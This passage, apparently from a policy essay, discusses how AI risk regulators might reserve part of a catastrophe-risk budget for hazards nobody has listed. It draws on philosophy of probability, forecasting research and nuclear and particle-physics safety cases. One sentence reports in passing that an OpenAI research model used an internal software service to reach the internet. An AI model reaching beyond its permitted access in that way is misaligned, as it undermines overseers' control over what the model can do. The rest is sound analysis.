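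Barnard also argued that two probabilities of one third need not mean the same thing if the people who gave them had considered different alternatives. A regulator comparing developers faces the same problem, because two developers might both report a known-hazard estimate of 1 in 12,500 when one of them had worked from a much shorter list. Egon Pearson, another statistician in the debate, suggested that people know at the start that their figures depend on the list but forget this by the time they reach the answer.

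The history of science gives some reason to expect that lists will be incomplete. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported and their successors accepted. He calls these "unconceived alternatives". Salmon gives the example of David Brewster, who argued in 1831 that the wave theory of light could not explain why some gases absorb certain very precise colours. The rival particle theory could not explain it either. The explanation came from atomic physics decades later, so the catch-all would have been the best choice in 1831.

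*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* presents Stanford's problem as a challenge to eliminative inference, in which people rule out theories until one remains. A developer who concludes that a system is safe after ruling out each listed hazard is reasoning this way. Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, applies the idea to criminal trials and argues that jurors should not treat guilt as proven if they have good reason to think there is a plausible story nobody has told. A juror can have such a reason without being able to put a percentage on it. Stanford's argument likewise makes a probability of zero hard to believe, but gives no reason to prefer 20% to 5%.

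### Setting probability aside for discoveries

Economists and philosophers say that someone's awareness grows when they come to see a possibility they had missed. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish refinement, which splits a possibility into finer ones, from expansion, which adds a possibility that none of the existing ones includes. Splitting "cyberattack" into attacks on hospitals and attacks on power grids is a refinement. Expansion is a problem for Bayesians because if the old possibilities already share all the probability, a new one has to start at zero, and no amount of evidence can then raise it.

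A catch-all covers every possibility nobody has thought of, so a new discovery divides an existing possibility rather than adding one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of doctors who discover a disease and split the old catch-all for a patient's symptoms into the new disease and a smaller catch-all. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off", and a regulator would draw on a reserve in the same way. Earman also saw the drawback that later discoveries get less and less. If a regulator began with a 20% reserve and gave each new hazard half of what was left, the first would get 10% of the budget and the fourth 1.25%, an eighth as much, just because it was found later. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never giving the catch-all a number, but a budget has to give its reserve one.

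The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that needs no reserve for unknown possibilities. Under their "reverse Bayesianism", the probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink in proportion when a new one is discovered, so the ratios between them stay the same. Four possibilities at 25% each would fall to 20% each if a fifth were given 20%. Romanovskiy, building on a counterexample by Steele and Stefánsson, argues that the rule has exceptions, because a discovery can also be evidence about the old possibilities. For instance, when OpenAI's research model used an internal software service to reach the internet, an assessor might reasonably have raised their estimate of the risk of losing control of a model relative to the risk of infrastructure failure.

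Even if rescaling works for beliefs, a regulator has a reason to reserve part of a risk budget in advance, because hazards do not behave like rival theories. The probabilities of rival theories must add up to one, so when a new theory gains probability, the others lose it. Discovering a fifth hazard does not make biological misuse any less likely. If the fifth adds 1 in 50,000 a year to four others of the same size, the estimated total rises from 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 10,000. The actual risk was already 1 in 10,000 while the system was running, before the discovery. Correcting the estimate afterwards does not help people who were exposed in the meantime, and this is the best theoretical argument for a reserve.

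Steele and Stefánsson disagree with de Canson about when a person's beliefs should include a catch-all for possibilities they haven't listed. Steele and Stefánsson reject a catch-all that covers every other way the world could be, because nobody can form a view of it. They accept a more modest one for whatever a person suspects they have left out, but only for people who have that suspicion. De Canson objects that anyone without the suspicion would then be certain that the truth is on their list. On that view, someone who could name only thrillers and comedies should bet their life that the next film will be one or the other. Romanovskiy thinks the arguments for always including a catch-all fail. A regulator can leave this dispute unresolved, because anyone debating a reserve already suspects that the list of hazards is incomplete.

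### Four names or nine

The simplest way to turn that suspicion into a number is to treat every entry on the list alike. Under the principle of indifference, possibilities get equal probabilities when nothing favours one over another. With N named hazards and a catch-all, each gets 1/(N + 1). The last column below shows the risk from unlisted hazards, K/N, with the known-hazard estimate K kept at 1 in 12,500 a year.

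| Named hazards | Share for the catch-all | Yearly risk from off the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 12,500 |
| 4 | 20% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 9 | 10% | 1 in 112,500 |
| 99 | 1% | 1 in 1,237,500 |

An assessor can go from four named hazards to nine without learning anything, by splitting cyberattack into attacks on banks, hospitals, power grids, water systems, ports and telephone networks. This halves the reserve, although the actual hazards have not changed. A developer who wanted a smaller reserve could therefore get one just by writing a longer list.

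Equal weights also give the same result whether the new entries are discoveries or relabelled hazards. Discovering five hazards would take the list from four names to nine and cut the catch-all to 10%, just as the splitting did. Perhaps the reserve should fall, because the list is more complete. But five discoveries in quick succession might equally suggest that many more hazards remain undiscovered, in which case the reserve should rise. Counting the entries does not show which interpretation is right.

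One possible fix is to count the hazards inside the catch-all too. If it contains m hazards, each as likely as each of the N named ones, its share is m/(N + m). With four named hazards and one unnamed hazard, the share is 20%, and it stays at 20% if every hazard is split in two, giving eight named and two unnamed. This solves the relabelling problem only if m is known. But m is one of the unknowns in Romanovskiy's container, so guessing m amounts to guessing the reserve.

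A regulator could instead publish an official list and forbid developers to subdivide it. This would stop the manipulation, but the size of the reserve would then depend on how officials drafted the list. A flat 20% reserve, whatever the number of entries, avoids both problems. The partition problem therefore rules out calculating the reserve from the number of entries, but leaves open whether a regulator may simply choose a figure.

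### What a bet reveals

Some Bayesians would say that the regulator does not need to derive anything. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a probability by the bets a person will accept. Someone who gives rain a probability of one half, for example, will accept a bet on it at even odds or better. On this view, which Savage largely shared, there is no further fact that could make the number wrong. De Finetti also argued that a person's probabilities must be consistent with one another, because someone with inconsistent probabilities can accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

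This answers the objection that a probability for unknown hazards is meaningless, but it allows almost any number. A reserve of 2% or 60% is as consistent with the other probabilities as 20%, provided that the others are adjusted to fit. Savage admitted, in a line Romanovskiy quotes, that the theory "does not censure the neighbor whom we find superstitious or paranoid".

It is also hard to infer a regulator's beliefs from her behaviour. A 20% reserve and a stricter target with no reserve can lead to exactly the same licensing decisions, so we cannot tell from those decisions alone whether the 20% is a belief about the world or a preference for caution.

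Steele and Stefánsson find a similar limit with solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. They imagine a policy-maker who would go ahead if she were sure the outcome would be one she can describe, but who refuses because of what she may have missed. If her preferences are consistent enough, her refusal shows that she expects the unforeseen outcomes to be bad enough and likely enough to outweigh the gains. Karni and Vierø have proved a theorem that supports this kind of inference. But the refusal gives only a lower bound on the probability she assigns to those outcomes. If the unforeseen loss would be a thousand times the gain, her probability must be above about 1 in 1,000, but it could be 1 in 900 or 1 in 2. She also cannot use this number to justify her decision, because it was inferred from that decision.

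Kay and King, the economists who wrote about radical uncertainty, reject assigning such probabilities at all. They argue that when people cannot list the possible outcomes, they should try to understand what is going on and look for plans that would hold up in many different futures, rather than attach probabilities to an incomplete list. This is sensible advice for someone who can wait or keep several options open, but a regulator deciding on an application has fewer options. Whether or not she writes down a number, she will license the system or refuse it, and her decision will allow some unknown risk or prevent it. Kay and King are right that having to decide does not give her a well-founded probability, but she cannot avoid judging the unknown risk by refusing to assign it one.

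### A range in place of a number

Imprecise probability is a compromise in which a person states a range, such as 5% to 40%, and widens it when the evidence is weaker. Wenmackers and Romeijn adopt an extreme version, allowing the catch-all any value strictly between 0 and 1.

That range is useless to a regulator. With a known-hazard estimate of 1 in 12,500 and c anywhere between 0 and 1, the total risk could be barely above 1 in 12,500 or close to certainty. If she requires a system to meet the target for every value in the range, she will never license anything. If she requires it to meet the target for at least one value, she will license every system whose known hazards fall below the target, ignoring unknown hazards. The range does not help her choose between these rules, which is a separate problem that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has discussed at length.

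A narrower range is more useful. If c lies between 5% and 40%, the total risk for the same system lies between 1 in 11,875 and 1 in 7,500. The target of 1 in 10,000 falls within that range, so the regulator cannot tell whether the system meets it. A system whose known hazards carry a risk of 1 in 20,000 would pass anywhere in the range, since its total risk could not exceed 1 in 12,000. The regulator can decide such cases without settling on a single value of c.

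In the unclear cases, the regulator still has to decide using a single number. Requiring the system to pass throughout the range means applying a 40% reserve, and accepting a pass at the most favourable value means applying a 5% reserve. A rule that takes some average gives a figure in between. The critic can then ask why the upper end is 40% and not 30% or 70%, the same complaint they made about 20%. A range represents the evidence more honestly, but its ends still have to be justified, and the principle of indifference cannot justify them.

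The philosopher Adam Elga has argued that rational people should assign an event a single probability rather than a range. In his example, someone is offered two bets on the same event, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it does not. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it does not. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability will want at least one of the bets, because the first is favourable if the probability is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%. Someone whose range runs from 10% to 80% finds neither clearly favourable, so many theories of imprecise probability would let them turn down both and miss the guaranteed $5.

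One reply is that a person who has refused the first bet can remember this and accept the second. That would avoid the loss without settling on a single probability, although the person would then need a rule for how earlier decisions should affect later ones. Even if Elga is right, he has shown only that a regulator should act on some definite number, not whether that number should be 3% or 30%.

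### Which reading of the reserve suffers?

A reserve can be an estimate, a convention or a choice about caution, and these arguments weaken the case for an estimate far more than the case for the other two. A figure for unknown hazards can't be derived from the length of a list or from the requirement that probabilities be consistent with one another. A regulator who claims that one in five AI catastrophes would come from a hazard not on the list needs evidence of how often similar lists have missed disasters, and a reason to think that AI is similar. An estimate of zero needs the same support, and Stanford's history is evidence against it.

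A reserve set by convention mostly withstands these objections. The partition problem affects it only if regulators calculate the reserve from the number of entries on the list. Barnard's point about comparing probabilities even supports a convention, because developers' totals are easier to compare if they all use the same list and hold back the same share. The regulator would still have to explain why the chosen share lies in a sensible range.

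The reserve is harder to assess as a choice about caution. The betting theory suits this view well because it treats the number as a record of what someone is prepared to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect a government to explain the restrictions it imposes, and a regulator could answer by describing how bad a catastrophe would be and what society would give up to avoid one. But how much caution is justified depends partly on the size of the unknown risk, so a regulator who gives up on estimating that risk exactly still needs a rough idea of it. If the risk were 1 in a billion a year, a 20% reserve could keep useful systems off the market for almost no gain in safety, and if it were 1 in 1,000, the same reserve would be far too small.

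## Does a weakly grounded number mislead the people who use it?

A regulator may have only a rough idea of the unknown risk, and "20%" looks more exact than that. Critics are therefore right to call the figure falsely precise if the regulator presents it as an estimate. But a figure can be too exact without leading the people who use it to make worse decisions. Critics assume that it does, and researchers can test that assumption.

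### How a guess could do harm

One worry is that caveats get lost as a number is passed on. An assessor might explain that a 20% reserve is an educated guess, but if the summary omits the explanation, the minister sees only "20%". Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992), in *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research*, argue that researchers usually know how good their own measurements are, but once a number reaches policymakers it is "implicitly presumed good". A margin of error doesn't solve the problem, because it shows only how much the readings vary, and a flawed method can produce readings that are close together but all wrong.

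Costanza and colleagues assert this without tracing any figure from one document to the next, but their worked example contains a small case of it. An earlier study of Louisiana wetlands added up the yearly value per acre of fishing, trapping, recreation and storm protection. It gave only a question mark for the value people place on keeping the wetlands for future use, or on knowing that they exist, although the researchers considered this value important. The subtotal of $168.78 left it out, and the "best estimate" then ran from $169 to $509.

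Readers may also anchor on a number, keeping their own estimates close to it even when it is irrelevant. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. A regulator who starts with a 20% reserve might likewise move only to 25% after seeing evidence that would have led someone who had never seen the 20% figure to choose 50%.

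A limit may also do harm if developers treat it as an allowance. In the invented budget, a developer whose biological risk is 1 in 200,000 a year could let it quadruple and still pass. If developers adjust their systems until the estimates just meet the limit, the systems that pass will also tend to be ones whose risks they have underestimated. British nuclear regulation counters this by requiring operators to keep reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even when they are within the limits. Limits stated in words can have the same effect. Under OpenAI's 2023 rule, a model could go from "low" to "medium" risk and still pass.

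### Choosing the convenient figure

*Keep it complex* (2010), by the science policy researcher Andy Stirling, is mainly about the politics of expert advice. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none, but their results differed by many orders of magnitude. Together, the studies could support almost any ranking of the technologies, so a government could call almost any energy policy "science based" by citing a study that supported it.

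Stirling concludes from his years on advisory committees that single, definitive answers are the most vulnerable to political manipulation. He wants experts to give "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out several reasonable interpretations and the assumptions behind each. The Bank of England's interest rate committee already works somewhat like this, publishing its members' different recommendations and the reasons for them. When Stirling mapped experts' disagreements about genetically modified crops, civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use", but the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them.

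Advisers could treat a reserve in the same way. One might recommend 5%, assuming that new models differ little from those already in use, and another might recommend 50%, assuming that each generation brings new kinds of danger. The regulator would then choose between them and explain why. Stirling thinks this makes it clearer which part of a decision comes from science and which from politics.

But a lobbyist can also choose from a list of reasonable figures. In Stirling's own example, governments could pick a convenient energy study because there were 63 of them. He accepts that plural advice is still subject to political pressure and claims only that it makes the pressure more visible. For a reserve, who chooses the figure matters more. If a regulator sets one percentage for every developer, companies can lobby over it once but cannot each choose their own. The EU Code lets each signatory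 decide the size of its safety margin, so it leaves more room for convenient choices than a fixed 20% would. Officials could limit those choices by rejecting any percentage that a company has not explained, as one insurance regulator does.

### A number with a grade attached

Funtowicz and Ravetz designed a notation called NUSAP (numeral, unit, spread, assessment, pedigree) to keep the caveats attached to the number. Spread is the margin of error. Pedigree is a set of three scores from 0 to 4, for the quality of the theory behind the number, the quality of the data and how widely other experts accept the result. The assessment, or grade, is the average of those scores, rescaled from 0 to 1. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, includes NUSAP in its guidance.

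Costanza and colleagues apply it to a forecast from the 1980s that the world would warm by between 1.6 and 4.5°C in about forty years. They rewrite this as 3°C, plus or minus 50%, with a grade of 0.5, because they score the theory, data and acceptance at 2 each. The 20% reserve in the invented budget, read as an estimate, might look like this:

| Part | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 2 | 20% of the target is 2 in 100,000 |
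| Unit | 10⁻⁵ catastrophes a year | The target is a yearly probability |
| Spread | F8 | The reserve could plausibly be 5% to 40% of the target, an eightfold range |
| Assessment | 0.2 | The pedigree scores 2 points out of 12 |
| Pedigree | 0, 1, 1 | There is no theory, the data are an educated guess, and the field is new |

The reserve can be written on one line as 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, F8, [0.2], {0, 1, 1}. Anyone who knows the notation can see that it has much weaker support than the warming forecast. The scores are judgments, and another assessor might give the data a 0. Costanza and colleagues describe the grade as a "suggestive index" and warn against using it in elaborate calculations.

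Even simple calculations can hide a bad grade. When Costanza and colleagues add two numbers, they average the grades, giving the larger number more weight. Suppose the known-hazard estimate is 8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, with a grade of 0.4, and the reserve is 2 × 10⁻⁵, with a grade of 0.2. The total risk of 1 in 10,000 would then score 0.36, which rounds to 0.4, the same as the known hazards alone. The reserve's grade hardly counts because the reserve is small, but nobody knows whether the unknown risk is small. When they multiply two numbers, they keep the lower grade. If the regulator guessed, again with a grade of 0.2, that unknown hazards add a quarter to the known risk, and multiplied by 1.25, the same total would score 0.2.

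The notation also suits the reserve only if the reserve is meant as an estimate. A definition or an assertion scores zero for theory, so a speed limit would score badly even though nobody intends it as a measurement. A regulator who holds back 20% as a convention should call it a convention rather than grade it as a weak estimate.

### What forecasters lose by rounding

Some critics would rather use words or broad categories than a number. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) measured how much accuracy geopolitical forecasters lose by doing this. It used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts answered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

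The researchers scored each forecast by its squared error, so a lower score is better. They then divided the scale from 0 to 100% into two, three or seven categories, rounded each forecast to the middle of its category and scored it again. Using two categories corresponds roughly to phrases such as "we judge that", using three to low, moderate and high confidence, and using seven to the standard vocabulary of American intelligence reports. The table shows how much worse the average score became.

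| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31% | 12% | 1.9% |
| Untrained people working alone | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 562% | 236% | 40% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their initial errors were tiny and partly because a few questions raise the averages. At the median, their scores worsened by 142%, 55% and 10%. Even so, the best forecasters clearly made finer distinctions than the official vocabulary allows. Education and numerical skill did little to explain who benefited from precision, but practice, teamwork and an hour of training all helped.

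These results are strong evidence against the general view that world politics is too complex for numerical judgments, but much weaker evidence for a reserve. Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data cannot show what happens over several years. IARPA, the agency that ran the tournament, also worded the questions so that everyone could later agree on the answers. Someone who estimates the risk from unknown AI hazards cannot describe the event and will probably never learn whether the estimate was good. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that forecasts of rare events are hard to score applies here too.

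The study also provides little evidence about very small probabilities. Most forecasts were multiples of 5%, whereas every figure in the invented budget is far below 1%. Rounding to seven equal categories would turn both 1 in 10 and 1 in 50,000 into about 7%. In this lowest category, rounding improved the median score for forecasters as a whole by 0.5%, although it made the average worse. So the tournament gives no reason to think people can distinguish 1 in 50,000 from 1 in 5,000.

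### What readers make of words

Words can mislead people at least as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he thought this meant the odds were good. The general who wrote the report had expected readers to take the phrase as "not too good".

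Climate scientists have the same difficulty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for a probability below 10%. According to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), the psychologist David Budescu found that members of the public took it to mean 41% on average, and took "very likely" to mean less certain than the IPCC intended. In surveys covering 24 countries and 17 languages, people again read the IPCC's phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

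Wording can also affect what readers think about. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025) describes a test in which people complete a sentence. Those who read that there is "a chance" of a flood usually continue with a reason to expect one, such as heavy rain, while those who read that a flood is "unlikely" give a reason not to expect one. Calling an unforeseen catastrophe "unlikely" might therefore encourage readers to think of reasons why a system is safe when a regulator wants them to look for what they have missed.

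In the international surveys, readers' interpretations came closer to the official meanings when the researchers put a numerical range beside each phrase. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to do this every time it uses one of its terms. The case for numbers is even stronger in an AI risk budget, because the IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. Risks of 1 in 200 and 1 in 50,000 would get the same label, although the first is fifty times the whole target in the invented budget.

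### Do numbers make people overconfident?

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran the most direct test of false precision in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. They asked whether numbers create an "illusion of rigor" that makes decision-makers too willing to act. In their first experiment, 208 national security officials and 1,458 online respondents read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces. Another 199 officials read only about the rescue. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the chances in words or in percentages.

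If anything, the percentages made people more cautious. Online respondents who saw numbers rated their support for the plans 0.45 points lower on a seven-point scale. In the smaller group of officials, average support for the rescue fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and willingness to wait for more information rose. The larger group of officials showed almost no difference.

This is evidence against the idea that numbers automatically make readers reckless. But both versions of the hostage scenario stressed that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information, so every reader was given the caveat. The experiment did not test the critics' main fear, which is about numbers that are passed on without their caveats. It also did not test whether readers anchor on a figure or treat a limit as an allowance.

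The second experiment found that using numbers can make the people who produce them less accurate. Respondents judged the chances that 35 statements about foreign affairs were true, using either percentages or seven standard phrases. Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used phrases, and online respondents 11% worse, because they chose extreme values too readily. These gaps shrank to 6% and 4% when the researchers used another method to convert the phrases into numbers. The least accurate respondents accounted for most of the gap. Among respondents with better-than-median scores, accuracy did not clearly differ between percentages and phrases.

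The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because their participants worked under different conditions. The tournament forecasters had practice, could revise their answers and eventually saw the outcomes, and their percentages contained useful information. The officials and online respondents only answered a survey. Someone setting a reserve is more like the survey respondents, since they don't see outcomes that could correct their estimates. If they were too certain about unlisted hazards, their figure would probably be too close to zero and the reserve too small.

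### Numbers for AI cyber risk

Some AI policy researchers want more numbers despite these problems. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. The paper compares the cyber thresholds of leading AI companies and finds that many are only loosely connected to evidence. Microsoft's, for example, depends on whether a model gives an attacker "meaningful uplift".

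A threshold can include exact numbers and still be vague. One critical threshold in the AI company Magic's policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate who, with three months and a $1 million budget for computing power, has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. The time and budget are exact, but "a substantial chance" could mean 10% or 60%. A reader could easily think the whole threshold is precise because parts of it are.

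Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, which link the steps towards a harm and give each step a probability that depends on earlier ones. Their example is phishing, where AI could affect how convincing messages are, how well attackers choose their targets and how many messages they send. A network could make caveats harder to lose, because anyone can look up the assumption behind each probability and change it. It can't supply the reserve for unknown hazards, though, because each step has to represent something the modellers have thought of. The paper doesn't test how officials would use the results, so the behavioural evidence still comes mainly from foreign policy and climate science.

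### How to write the reserve down

A regulator worried about false precision might round the reserve to the nearest power of ten. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2023) argues against this because the rounding error carries over into later calculations. If an analyst rounds a 12% risk of famine to 10%, everyone who uses the figure inherits an error of one sixth. In the invented budget, a reserve of 20% would round to 10%, and the limit for each of the four hazards would loosen from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 44,000. A developer with a biological risk of 1 in 45,000 would pass only because of the rounding. Lewis would keep the more exact figure and separately state how resilient it is, meaning how much it would be likely to change with more information.

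A range such as 5% to 40% represents the evidence more fairly, and the climate surveys suggest that readers understand ranges better than words alone. But the regulator still has to publish a single figure to decide applications. A grade could help preserve the caveat, provided that the reserve is listed separately rather than merged into a total. None of the experiments tested whether officials make better decisions when they see a grade.

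The safest wording would probably distinguish the rule from the evidence. A regulator could announce that every developer must hold back 20%, explain that this figure is a convention, and add that the evidence would fit anything from 5% to 40%. A reader who later finds "20%" in another document could at least trace it back to that explanation. Careful wording will not stop developers from using up their limits; preventing that requires a separate duty to keep reducing risk. Careful wording may not stop anchoring either, so the regulator could occasionally ask people who have not seen the current figure to propose a new one.

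## Is leaving the reserve out the same as setting it at zero?

The main argument for a reserve is that leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero. Benjamin and colleagues make a similar point about NASA's safety margins. The argument is mostly right, but it proves less than some of its defenders want it to.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The regulator has to approve the system or refuse it.
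2. The risk target, T, limits the probability of catastrophe from every source, listed or not.
3. The rule approves any system whose known-hazard estimate, K, is no higher than T.
4. The total risk is K plus the risk from unknown hazards, U.
5. So a system with K equal to T meets the target only if U is zero.
6. A regulator who uses this rule is therefore treating U as zero.

Few people deny that the regulator has to choose. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risk from AI with the decision to launch Challenger, argues that there is "no alternative" to rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020) dismisses numerical estimates of existential risk from technology as guesswork, but partly agrees, insisting that standing still is as risky as moving. A regulator can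 ask for more tests or allow a limited release, but these choices also permit some risk or give up some benefit.

The claim that T covers every source is easier to reject. A regulator could announce that the target applies only to hazards on the list, and the rule would then assume nothing about U. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, takes roughly this position. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains that the FAA's probability limits are only for assessing "statistically controllable" causes of failure and are not "accident-rate goals or expectations". This position is honest, but a regulator who takes it can no longer tell the public that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000.

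The third step is true of some rules but not others. OpenAI's 2023 rule, which let a model pass with a medium score in every category, was a non-numerical version of letting K rise to T. The step is false of a rule that stops K at 80% of T. The fourth step assumes that K is accurate, which critics have good reason to question. The weakest point is the move from step 5 to step 6, because step 5 is about a system that has used up the whole target, and many systems will not have.

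### What an approval assumes

A system meets the target if K + U is no more than T, or equivalently if U is no more than T − K. Approving a system therefore means acting as if unknown hazards add at most T − K. The table shows how much this is in the invented budget, where T is 1 in 10,000 a year, if the regulator keeps no reserve.

| Known-hazard estimate (K) | Room left for unknown hazards (T − K) | Share of the target |
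|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 11,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 50,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 10,100 | about 1 in 1 million | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | none | 0% |

Leaving the reserve out sets it at zero in the rule, because the rule then lets K rise all the way to T. A particular system may still have plenty of slack. If its known hazards add up to 1 in 20,000, half the target is unused even though no reserve was required, and a 20% reserve would not change the decision. But the rule doesn't preserve that slack, so the same developer can use it up next year with a more capable model.

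American nuclear power offers some evidence that slack is common. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, describe how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once required every plant to examine itself for vulnerability to severe accidents. The Commission set no official target, but most plants reported a core damage frequency comfortably below the figure they took to be the target. Youngblood and Dezfuli are wary of such results in general, because modellers tend to ease off once the answer looks good enough and may have reached it by relying on barely adequate equipment. So part of the slack may come from how people build the model.

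A critic could also object that acting as if U is small is different from believing it. A regulator might suspect that the unknown risk is large and approve the system anyway, because she cannot measure it. Many officials probably do this. She would then not hold a silly belief, but she would be knowingly accepting more risk than her own target allows.

### Caution that is already there

Critics have a better reply, which is that the budget may already contain caution under another name. A reserve would then count it twice.

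Suppose assessors are unsure about the four known hazards and double their best estimate for each, to be safe. They report a total of 1 in 12,500, which is just within the limit set by a 20% reserve, but their best estimate is only 1 in 25,000. The regulator thinks she has kept 20% of the target free when she has kept 60%. Another system, with a best estimate of 1 in 22,000, would be reported at 1 in 11,000 and fail, although its best estimate uses less than half the target. If the unknown risk is small, people lose a useful system for almost no gain in safety.

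Engineers can also build caution into a system's design. According to Youngblood and Dezfuli, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the safety systems of power plants to tolerate failures, and NASA requires the same of crewed spacecraft. One reason is that an unforeseen cause may break even a component with a good record. A backup pump helps against causes that nobody listed, unless the same cause breaks both pumps. Cutting an AI model off from the internet during training similarly helps against unlisted hazards. These measures reduce U itself, so a regulator who ignores them may demand too large a reserve. Youngblood and Dezfuli warn that designing for the worst case has often led engineers to add too much margin or to miss problems outside the worst case.

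Nobody outside the company can check hidden caution. The regulator sees 1 in 12,500 and cannot tell whether the assessors doubled their estimates or halved them. She also cannot compare two developers who report the same total. The caution can also disappear without anyone breaking a rule. If a new team replaces the doubled figures with its best estimates, K falls by half on paper, and the company can add real risk until K is back at the limit.

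Pessimistic estimates for listed hazards may also add too much or too little to cover unlisted ones. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that conservative estimates protect against unlucky values within a model but not against a mistake in the model. It describes the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb produced 15, mainly because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout reached part of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed one man. A planner who had prepared for 8 megatons would still have faced almost twice that yield.

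Double counting is a real problem, but it is a better argument for openness than for leaving the reserve out. The regulator could ask developers for their best estimates and make them state any added caution separately, so that she can count it once. This seems practical, at least for safeguards, since the results of the American nuclear examinations went into a database showing which safety strategies each plant had relied on for each kind of accident. The regulator still could not count caution meant for errors in the known estimates as cover for unknown hazards, but she would know what she was adding together.

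### When the safety argument is wrong

*Probing the Improbable* also contains the best-known mathematical treatment of the problem. Imagine reading a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The argument might rest on a false theory or a poor model, or contain a slip in the arithmetic. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

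P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. The report supplies only P(X|A).

Suppose a developer estimates in its safety case that the yearly risk is 1 in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the case contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1 in 100. The total risk is then about 11 in a million: just under 1 in a million from the possibility that the case is sound, and 10 in a million from the possibility that it is flawed. About nine-tenths of the total therefore comes from the chance of a serious flaw. In the paper's example, a claimed risk of one in a billion becomes just over one in a million.

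This is a more exact version of the implicit zero. Anyone who reads K as the total risk is assuming either that the safety case cannot be flawed or that a flawed case is no more dangerous than a sound one. The extra term is broader than a reserve for unknown hazards, because it also covers miscalculations and known hazards that the assessors badly underestimated.

Both extra inputs are judgments, but one is easier to make because there is some evidence on how often experts get things wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers in which journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. The study's statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of seriously flawed papers is presumably higher.

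They also examine the safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had around 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a mistake. The argument had relied too heavily on the Earth's survival so far, since nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate was lower still, at below 1 in a trillion per year, which shows that a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean the danger is greater.

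That makes the remaining input, the risk if the argument is flawed, very hard to judge. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva that some feared might produce a black hole. They calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written the main safety analysis, spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰. The paper argues that such an estimate is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen at the estimated odds.

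The next table starts from the same claimed risk of 1 in a million and shows the total risk, in millionths, when each judgment is raised or lowered tenfold.

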